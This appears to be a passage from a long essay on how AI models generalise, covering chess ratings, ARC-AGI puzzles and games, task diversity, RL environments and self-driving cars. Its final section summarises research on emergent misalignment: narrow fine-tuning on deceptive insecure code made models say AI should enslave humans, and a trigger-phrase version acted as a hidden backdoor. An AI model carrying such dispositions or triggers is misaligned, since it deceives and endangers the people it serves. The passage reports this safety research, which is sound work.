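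Most of this strength depends on written reasoning. On the leaderboard, GPT-5.4 has a rating of 1148 with high reasoning and 172 with none, and Claude Opus 4.6 has 1174 with medium reasoning and 7 with none. Without reasoning, both are rated below a program that plays random legal moves, which has a rating of 400. If these models mainly recalled good moves, they should be able to produce many of them without writing anything first. The reasoning could still consist partly of recalling one pattern after another.

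GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023, is an exception. It writes no reasoning and is rated 1643, while the ordinary GPT-3.5 Turbo is rated −500. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, is rated 1587 with high reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore play at about the same level, presumably by very different means, so we can't tell from a rating alone how a model chooses its moves.

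Varying the openings can make ordinary games less familiar. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, ran tournaments between models available in February 2026 and found that all of them favoured the Sicilian Defence, one of the most popular openings. When each game began from one of 20 common openings, the ranking stayed much the same. The models' results therefore don't depend on one memorised opening, but this is a mild test because the other openings are well known too.

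In the games where the models could choose their openings, they were about level early on and the differences appeared later. Illegal attempts also became more common later in the game, especially among the weaker models. This fits the idea that play gets worse as positions become rarer. But the weaker models were usually losing by then, and a losing player is often in check, which caused many of the illegal moves on scattered boards.

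Bhaskar and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026 by asking for the best move and a prediction of the moves that would follow. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a first move without a serious mistake in 89.0% of ordinary positions, but its whole predicted line was free of mistakes in only 63.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 86.8% and 61.5%. Nearly three in ten of the sound first moves therefore came with a faulty continuation. A model would produce results like this if it recalled a good move and justified it afterwards, but also if it calculated the line and made more errors further ahead, as people do.

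The same paper gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rating of 2071, almost 500 points above its leaderboard rating, so ratings from different set-ups can't be compared directly. But within the leaderboard, both models in the atomic-chess study are more than 1,000 points below Gemini 4 Carbon. Repeating that study with stronger models would show whether the gap in performance between standard and atomic chess narrows as a model gets better at standard chess, or whether the extra skill applies mostly to standard chess.

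## Can a model adapt to a new task while it is being tested?

Atomic chess changes only one rule of chess, so most of what a model has learned about the game still applies. Chollet wanted a test in which experience of earlier problems would help much less. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which each puzzle has its own rule that the solver has to infer from a few examples.

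*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzles that typically show three pairs of coloured grids. Each pair has an input and the output that a hidden rule produces from it. The solver then receives a new input and has two attempts at its output. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

In one of the public training puzzles, each input is a 3 by 3 grid with some coloured cells on a black background, and each output is a 9 by 9 grid made of nine blocks. Wherever the input has a coloured cell, the block in the same place is a copy of the whole input. The other blocks are black. If the input's coloured cells form an L, the output is a large L made of small Ls. The rule fits in one line of code. With rows and columns numbered from 0, the output cell (r, c) copies the input cell (r mod 3, c mod 3) if the input cell (⌊r/3⌋, ⌊c/3⌋) is coloured,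 and is black otherwise. (The brackets mean rounding down.)

This rule is little help with the next puzzle, where loose cells might fall to the bottom of the grid. Each puzzle is a new task with about three examples, whereas a pet classifier can learn its one task from thousands of photographs. The designers wrote the puzzles by hand to make them differ from one another, and they keep the ones used for official scores private. Solvers need only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object, which children typically acquire before the age of four. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

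A second version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. It kept the same format, but its rules combine several steps. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds for one from the second.

With this format, a developer can't collect many examples of one puzzle, so the only way to achieve dense coverage is to generate so many different puzzles that almost any new one closely resembles some of them.

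### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched on 25 March 2026, replaces the fixed examples with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and how to win by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. In a game code-named ls20, for example, the player steers a block around a map and has to change a symbol until it matches the one at the exit.

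The foundation tried to make each game new. As a practical check, it considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately use mostly different mechanics.

The score rewards learning from few actions. For each level a player completes, it is

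S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the player took and h is the number a typical successful person took on a first attempt. A system that needs 100 actions where a person needed 10 gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%. Only actions in the game count, so a system can think for as long as it likes between them.

In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2026) reported a human score of 100%, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. But OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

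### Three ways to adapt

Ordinary training ends before a model meets any of these tasks, so the model can only adapt by doing something during the test. Test-time training continues to adjust the weights on the new puzzle itself. A typical system works like this:

1. It starts with a network that has already trained on many other puzzles.
2. It turns the few examples into a larger set by rotating, reflecting and recolouring all the grids in the same way. Three pairs in eight orientations make 24, and each way of swapping the colours makes 24 more.
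3. It uses gradient descent to fit the network to this set.
4. It has the adjusted network answer several versions of the test input, reverses the rotations and colour changes, and submits the most common answers.
5. It restores the original weights before the next puzzle.

This method is compatible with Chollet's view that networks interpolate. If a network can handle only cases similar to examples in its training data, the system can generate examples similar to the new puzzle and train on those.

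Program search looks for a short program that turns every example input into its output. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, tried combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the private puzzles. The number of combinations grows quickly, since a library of 100 operations gives 100 million four-step programs. More recent systems therefore have a language model propose programs, run them on the examples and revise the ones that come closest. For the L puzzle, a first attempt might copy the input into all nine blocks. Its output would have copies in blocks that should be black, which suggests the program needs a condition. A program that passes every example can still be wrong, because several rules may fit the same three pairs.

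In long written reasoning, the model proposes a rule in words, checks it against the examples and tries another if it fails. Chollet and colleagues report that, on the same puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote 138,000. The weights stay fixed, so anything the model works out about the puzzle exists only in the text and in the network's calculations on it. A rule stated in words can't be run on the examples as code can, so the model may check it incorrectly.

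### From 0% to 91% on the puzzles

Language models that answered directly, without any of these methods, scored very low on the first version: OpenAI's GPT-3 got 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o got 5% in 2024. Chollet estimates that developers scaled up such base models roughly 50,000-fold while their scores rose from 0% to about 10%. Simple program search had reached up to 50% years earlier.

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. The higher score cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. Chollet, who had argued for years that larger models would not be enough, wrote for ARC Prize that o3 was "a genuine breakthrough" and that it fixed language models' inability to recombine knowledge at test time. He speculated that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, guided by a second model that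 evaluated them.

OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so the training's effect on the score is unknown. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one with the record score.

Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2 but soon rose. ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model in December 2025, at 37.6%. A harness from the company Poetiq, which had the model revise its own answers repeatedly, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $30.

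The foundation's annual contest is stricter because entries run without internet access on limited hardware. The winning private score was 24.03% in 2025. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the foundation announced on 4 December 2026 that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25% and that four teams had passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize.

### How the offline systems work

The 2025 winners, a team from NVIDIA, generated large numbers of artificial puzzles, trained a model of 4 billion weights on them and then used test-time training on each new puzzle. Despite this extensive preparation for the format, the model failed on three-quarters of the private puzzles.

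The strongest systems of 2026 start with much more capable open models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to fit on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of the model separately write and test programs for the puzzle. Another stage then inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

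In the games, Frieder's agents test guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions. A long game produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. This system scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. Frieder did no training on the test games, but one selected entry for each contest used a model that had been given extra reinforcement learning beforehand. Frieder concludes that no single component accounts for the results.

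Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for research papers with a similar idea. Their system gives a model the full record of what it observed and did, and lets it search that record with code. Fox also worked on the harness that had helped Claude Opus 4.6 a lot in one game and not at all in another. Tufa Labs won the private ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. It had also won a small preview contest in August 2025, with 12.58%, by training a network to predict which actions would change the picture and then trying those actions.

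Some of this adaptation can be done without neural networks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program search that uses none and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. Combined with the 2025 winner, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so the two methods must solve partly different puzzles.

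### Six months on the games

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. The first level of a five-level game counts for one-fifteenth of the score, so a system would get 0.50% by finishing only the first level, at human speed, in about one game in 13. Progress was slow until the summer and then very fast.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Official or standard harness | Provider adapter |
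|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. Faisal reports the December figures.

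If GPT-6 Astra had finished every level at the same pace, a score of 62.7% would mean it took about 26% more actions than the human baseline. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, or some $340 a game if it covered the 55 games in that private set, while the foundation paid its human testers at most about $21 a game. The benchmark measures how much a system learns from each action, so a system that uses a great deal of computation to learn can still get full marks.

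### Why does the harness matter so much?

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble to memory. The model reasons privately before each action, but the official harness discarded that reasoning after each move. On the next turn the model could read its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work the game out again. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 frames.

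OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning and summarising long records instead of cutting them off. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one-sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but ARC Prize has since measured large gaps of the same kind.

A person who had to forget every thought after each move, and carry on from a few notes, would also play these games badly. Neither setting contains any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products, so the adapter score seems a fair measure of how well the product adapts. The standard score measures something narrower, which is how well a model adapts when its notes are its only memory. That score is still useful for comparing companies. Claude Fable 5.2 may lead GPT-6.2 Astra on it because Claude keeps better notes.

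GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning efforts support this explanation. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every level from medium up. More thinking per turn apparently made up for some of the lost memory, but made little difference when no memory was lost. ARC Prize also reports that Astra invented a shorthand for each game's rules and current state, which would make its notes more useful.

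Other harnesses supply a strategy as well as a memory. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one that tells the model to write a program simulating the game:

1. The program reduces each frame to the few facts that matter, such as the player's position.
2. It predicts what those facts will be after a given action.
3. The agent takes an action, compares the prediction with the real result and corrects the program if they differ.
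4. Once the predictions are reliable, the agent searches for a winning sequence inside the program and only then plays it.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games inside this harness, compared with 13.3% in the official one. Part of that improvement comes from the advice to write a simulator, which counts as preparation by Chollet's developer-aware standard.

The agent still has to discover each game's rules, which is harder than checking a program against three fixed examples. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that there is generally no complete way to check a proposed model of an unknown game. A simulator might reproduce every frame so far and still be wrong about what happens when the agent presses a key it has never tried.

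### Did adaptation add the ability, or was it there already?

Chollet thinks that search or learning during the test lets a model recombine knowledge, which a trained network cannot do on its own. The main evidence is that the score barely rose over a long period of scaling up static models, then jumped when o3 began to reason at length. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that the newest base models were still poor at the first version's puzzles in March 2026.

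Very small networks provide separate evidence, because they can't store much knowledge from earlier training. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 weights and is trained from random values on each puzzle alone, although its developers built their knowledge of the puzzle format into the network's design. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids, on the principle that a short description is likely to have captured the rule. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each.

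Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that also starts from scratch and reaches 44%. It trains on about a thousand puzzles together, including the examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. It may score so much higher than CompressARC partly because it can reuse what puzzles have in common, though the two designs differ in other ways.

The opposite reading is that the trained network already had the ability and the test kept it from using it. The best evidence is the effect of the harness, which took GPT-6 Astra from 62.7% to 99.9% without any change to its weights. The adapter does no reasoning of its own, so if the system nearly always wins once it can retain its earlier reasoning, the knowledge of how to explore an unfamiliar game must have been in the weights.

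Better weights help a great deal when the software stays the same. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tested two models in the same simulator-writing harness. GPT-5.4 scored 41.29% on the public games and GPT-5.5 scored 58.12%. In NVIDIA's harness, GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1%. Changing only the software also matters a great deal, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 85.1% in three different setups.

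The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Training can give a network a general procedure for forming and testing guesses, but the network needs several steps and somewhere to keep the results to carry it out. Similarly, a person who knows long division needs paper to divide large numbers, but the method comes from the person. These results do count against Chollet's stronger claim that fixed weights allow only retrieval, because Astra's weights were fixed while it worked out games that had been kept from its developers. They don't contradict his narrower claim about networks that answer in a single pass.

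### Had the puzzles become familiar?

A third explanation is that developers have trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the test puzzles are no longer new. Chollet and colleagues concluded in their report on the 2025 contest that this was happening to both sets of puzzles, whether by accident or by design, and called it knowledge overfitting. The public and private puzzles are similar enough that practice on the public ones prepares a model for the private ones, even though it hasn't stored the private answers.

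*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could prepare a model for the test in advance. The model invents puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the company trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this could produce millions of solved puzzles, enough to sample the space of likely rules densely. The model would then have little need to adapt during the test.

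The foundation's published evidence is one line of Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. The foundation had sent the puzzle as a grid of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the colours ARC's own software assigns to those digits. The model's training data had clearly included information about ARC. But the colour code appears in a great deal of public software and writing about the puzzles, so its use here doesn't show that the model was trained on puzzles, or that such training raised its score. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell how large the effect is.

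Some systems are also known to have been trained on the test's format. OpenAI told the foundation that o3 had trained on the public puzzles, and the 2025 winners published their use of artificial ones. One way to measure the effect of this training would be to present the same rules in a form that nobody has practised on, such as hexagonal cells with letters in them, and see how far the scores fall. People would have to try the new form too, since it might be harder to read.

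The games were meant to rule out this explanation, and for the earliest models they largely did. GPT-5.4 was already on the official ranking when the foundation published the public games, so it can't have trained on them, apart from three that had been available as a preview since July 2025. In Rodionov's harness it still completed 8 of the 25. Rodionov had also looked for ways an agent with broad access to its computer could learn about a game without playing it, and blocked the ones that turned up. This is good evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar games, although someone who knew the format designed the harness.

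This explanation is harder to rule out for later models. After March, anyone could study the 25 public games and generate thousands more like them, and scores on the private games rose steeply over the following months. Most of the private games' mechanics are different, which limits how much practice on such games would help with any particular private one. Practice could still teach general habits, such as pressing each key once at the start and watching what moves. These habits would help in any unfamiliar game, so it is debatable whether learning them is overfitting or learning to explore.

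OpenAI also says that, outside the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. This can't be the result of practice on ARC games. But it is a single success, and players have discussed the original *Slay the Spire* online for years.

A new test format is most informative in its first weeks, before developers have had time to prepare for it. The next opportunity should come with ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether a system can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. Low scores would be ambiguous, because creating ideas may be harder than anything in the earlier versions, even for a model that had learned to adapt. High scores would be much easier to interpret if the models had finished training before the launch.

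## Can training on enough different tasks make new tasks familiar?

Training a model on thousands of generated puzzle games samples the space of possible games, much as an image classifier's training set samples the space of possible photographs. Each game has its own rules, but a game the model has never played may be just another sample from the same space. Local generalisation would then apply to whole tasks instead of individual cases. Covering the space of tasks densely would be as hard as covering any other space with many dimensions, so the approach can only work if the model learns something that the tasks have in common.

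### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) looked for the number of different training tasks at which a model becomes able to solve new ones, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They studied in-context learning, in which a trained model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

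Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. A small transformer received a prompt with up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight random inputs and one output. To make the output, the researchers multiplied each input by the matching number in w, summed the results and added some noise. The transformer had to predict the output for the next set of inputs. Every training prompt used a task from a fixed set, and the researchers varied the size of that set up to about a million tasks. They then tested the transformer on tasks outside the set.

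There are two good ways to do this. One is to store the training tasks and use whichever fit the examples best:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here wᵢ is a stored task, Eᵢ is its total squared error on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other is ridge regression, a standard method that calculates the answer from the examples alone:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

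where X holds the inputs, y holds the outputs and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose each task were to multiply the input by a fixed number, and the training tasks used only 2 and 5. A prompt shows that an input of 1 gives 3 and an input of 2 gives 6, so the hidden number is 3 and an input of 4 should give 12. With the noise level from the experiment (σ² = 0.25), the first method puts almost all its weight on the stored 2 and predicts 8, while ridge regression predicts 11.4.

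Storing the training tasks gives the lowest possible error on them, so training favours this method. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched it and did badly on new tasks. With more, the transformer moved gradually towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training on the same tasks pushed it back towards storing them. Above the threshold, further training brought it closer to ridge regression, even though storing the tasks would have given a lower training error.

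Closely packed training tasks can't explain this. When each task had 32 numbers instead of eight, the threshold rose only to about 65,536 tasks, enough for a grid with about 1.4 points in each direction. The transformer also beat a version of the first method that blurred each stored task to cover nearby ones. It had apparently learned a procedure that works for any task of this kind, much as the networks that grokked modular addition did. Some of the same factors mattered here too. Weight decay lowered the threshold, while enlarging a small transformer raised it by giving the model more room to store tasks.

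Models can also lose this ability. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found the same two strategies in three kinds of problem. With an intermediate number of training tasks, their transformers first generalised to new tasks, then went back to memorising the old ones as training continued, even though their training scores steadily improved.

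### Leaving out part of the task space

In those experiments, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task was a direction in a ten-dimensional space, and each transformer trained only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformers did well on directions within it and poorly on those outside it. At larger angles, they did about equally well in every direction, including the exact opposite of the fixed one. With noisy data, the threshold was about 135 degrees.

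These limits exclude only a small share of the possible tasks. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given one, so those within 120 degrees of it make up about 94% of the total, and those within 135 degrees make up more than 99%. The excluded tasks were still up to 60 degrees from the nearest training task, so generalising to them is real extrapolation, but it required very broad training coverage, and half of all directions was not enough.

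The tasks were also all linear. Ridge regression fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to any data. A transformer that has learned only this method will get a curved relation wrong, however many linear tasks it was trained on. Goddard and colleagues saw similar transitions in nonlinear problems, but they had to choose to include those problems.

### From simulators to practice environments

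Robotics researchers were using a version of this idea before language models made it popular. Training a real robot is slow and can break equipment, so developers often use a simulator, which never matches the real world exactly. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's lighting, colours, friction and other properties so widely that the real world should fall within the range. Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres (*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, 2017).

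Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automatically widened the ranges of simulated conditions whenever the network coped with the current ones. The real hand could still turn the cube when the researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied some of its fingers together. The simulator had included neither, but it had varied friction, which is one of the main things a glove changes. The hand completed only 20% of the hardest scrambles.

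Language-model developers now do something similar with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. They build environments, which are programs that set problems and score the answers. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, wrote 400 of these, covering tasks such as sorting, Sudoku and finding integrals. Each can generate endless problems and makes them harder once the model gets 90% right. The researchers trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, then tested them on 50 others. Every model did better when trained on more environments. As in the regression experiment, unlimited practice on one task did not work as well as practice on a variety of tasks.

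The same team built the 50 test environments and the training ones from the same kinds of sources, so the test tasks were new but of a fairly familiar kind. Six public tests of mathematics, programming and logic differed more from the training tasks. Training on all 400 environments raised one model's average score on these six tests by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training instead raised it by 0.49 points, using more than three times as much computing power.

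Results are weaker when a model is trained in one environment and tested in another with different controls. Xi, Guo and colleagues (*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, 2026) trained each model in one of five environments and tested it in all five. The table shows the change in score, in points out of 100, for a model with 7 billion weights.

| Trained in | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
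|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a simple grid) | 21.8 | −3.2 |

The gains averaged about 41 points in the environments a model had trained on and 3.4 points in others. Transfer was best between environments with obvious similarities. Training on SearchQA raised the score on WebShop, which also requires good search queries, by 18.5 points. Training in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this drop to BabyAI listing the available actions at every step, which the model came to depend on. But a smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so this can't be the whole explanation.

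These two studies don't contradict each other, since Xi and colleagues trained each of these models in one environment and Zeng and colleagues used as many as 400. Xi and colleagues' test environments also differed more from their training environments, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the number of environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that people use "environment scaling" to mean collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, or building worlds with new rules, and only the last exposes a model to changes in the rules.

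Synthetic training problems can be more useful than real ones if they are more varied. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The two sets of problems differed in origin as well as variety, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of environments.

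It is also unclear how quickly the benefit of adding environments runs out. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns in training models to use software tools, because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second would probably have helped less even without diminishing returns.

### Self-driving cars and rare events

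Chollet's example of broad generalisation was a car that can drive itself anywhere. Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, had driven 270 million autonomous miles by September (Waymo, 2026). Over that distance, an event that happens once every million miles would occur about 270 times, which is probably enough to learn from, but one that happens once every billion miles would have only a 24% chance of occurring at all.

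Events this rare still matter if there are many kinds of them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, each happening once every billion miles. A fleet will meet one of them about every 100,000 miles, or 2,700 times in 270 million miles. By then it will have met only about 2,400 of the 10,000 kinds, so there is a 76% chance that the next rare event will be of a new kind. These figures are invented, but they show how a fleet can have enormous experience of ordinary driving and very little of most kinds of rare event. Lehman and colleagues mention a trailer carrying traffic lights, which a person would immediately recognise as cargo.

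Simulation can supply some of the missing examples. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator, the Waymo World Model, that generates matching images and lidar data (distance measurements made with lasers) for scenes such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and a palm-lined street under snow. According to The Decoder, most driving simulators are trained only on a company's own driving data. Waymo's simulator builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on many varied videos, so it can generate things Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as an elephant.

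The general video model makes unusual scenes much easier to cover, but someone or something still has to choose which ones to generate. Elephants become a known unknown once a developer asks for them. The simulated scenes must also be accurate in the ways that matter for driving. A flood can look convincing while the simulator is wrong about the water's depth or how the car will handle in it.

Expansion to new cities is a rough test of how much the existing coverage carries over. Waymo (2025) says that in each new city it compares its driving with an established baseline, looks for local differences and adjusts the software if necessary. It says these differences are "becoming fewer with every city". We would expect this if American cities all came from one distribution that the company has nearly covered. But the company has an interest in reporting such progress, and it doesn't say how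 many differences it found.

Waymo still collected some new data for new cities in 2026. In Sacramento, people first drove its cars by hand to familiarise the system with the city (Waymo, 2026). Before opening in Denver, Waymo prepared its software for snow with runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York (Quartz, 2026). The snow runs are a good example of learning parts separately, since driving in Michigan snow can prepare a car for snow in Denver without anyone sampling every Denver street in winter.

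The process can be quick. On 8 July, Waymo (2026) announced that its driverless cars would soon carry employees in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. By 2 September, three of those cities were opening to the public, bringing the service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). This is a considerable achievement, but it isn't yet Chollet's broad generalisation, which would require the cars to cope with a new place without further human help.

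### Is wide coverage enough in practice?

If developers can keep widening training coverage faster than customers encounter situations outside it, the distinction between local and extreme generalisation may seem to matter only to theorists. Waymo reports that its cars are involved in 11 times fewer serious-injury collisions than human drivers, and a passenger has no reason to care which kind of generalisation produces that result. Lehman and colleagues partly agree, accepting that in many business-as-usual situations a model may not need to handle the unforeseen if its training covered enough similar ones.

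They object that the world keeps producing new kinds of situation. They borrow the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where one can work out the odds, and uncertainty, where one can't. Nobody could have estimated the chance that someone would invent the wheel, because describing the wheel would have meant inventing it. Another economist, Milton Friedman, rejected the distinction and argued that we may treat people as if they gave a probability to every conceivable event. Even if he was right about people, a developer who gives some unspecified surprise a 1% chance still has no example of it to put in the simulator.

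Lehman and colleagues argue that training across many tasks doesn't escape this problem, because the developer now specifies a distribution of tasks instead of cases, and there is no particular reason to expect a model to cope with tasks outside it. The best strategy in such training is to recognise a familiar kind of task and apply the solution already learned for it.

The regression experiment is a partial counterexample. Recognising a stored task was the best strategy there too, but above the threshold the transformers learned a more general method that training did not directly reward. Training on many tasks can therefore produce more generality than it requires. That generality covered linear tasks, however, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it would extend to other kinds of problem.

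How much this matters depends on how often new kinds of situation turn up and how much harm a mistake does. A writing assistant that mishandles one odd request in 10,000 is still useful. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar mushroom that shares its features with several edible ones. A system that interpolates from those would class it as edible, but the sensible response is to leave it alone, because being wrong could be fatal. They also point out that copies of one system fail together. If hundreds of cars run the same software and meet the same strange weather, they may all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers would make different ones.

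Their alternative is to learn from evolution, which keeps producing varied organisms while unforeseen events eliminate the ones that can't cope. They cite zebra mussels, which spread from Europe to the Great Lakes and thrived there. However, we notice the species that thrive after such a move and not the ones that die out on arrival. Evolution as a whole is robust partly because it continues even when most of its experiments fail, but a car company can't accept that many failures, at least outside a simulator.

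### When narrow training has broad effects

So far, training has mostly affected tasks that resemble the training tasks. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) appears to show a much broader effect. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a chosen set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

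When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same kind of code hardly had this effect, so the code alone did not cause it. The difference was whether the answer implied that the assistant was deceiving the user or helping them. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and seemed normal without it.

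Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, in models as small as half a billion weights (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*). In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally bad characters in text. Strengthening this pattern made a model's answers misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

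This suggests why the effects of such narrow training can spread so far. A language model has already trained on text by and about all sorts of people, so it can produce the words of a helpful expert or a malicious one. Fine-tuning on deceptive code may make the malicious character more likely everywhere. The model would then be selecting from behaviour that its original training had covered densely, so the result is consistent with Chollet's account of local generalisation. It also shows that resemblance to the fine-tuning examples poorly predicts where the effects of fine-tuning will appear.

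The models in these experiments carried over a disposition (a tendency to act in a certain way) rather than a competence (the ability to get something right). Nobody would expect a model to get better at chess or medicine by practising writing insecure code. A single shift among things a model can already do can change its disposition, but a new competence may need a procedure that the model doesn't yet have. The BabyAI result may be a small example of this difference. The habit of relying on a list of actions perhaps carried over to online shopping, while most of the skill at moving around a grid was useless there.

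Safety training relies on dispositions spreading to new situations, because developers can't list every situation in which a model should be honest. If bad conduct can spread from a few thousand examples, good conduct may spread too, and the quick repair in OpenAI's experiments supports this. But a small amount of bad data could also cause bad conduct in situations where no one would think to look for it.

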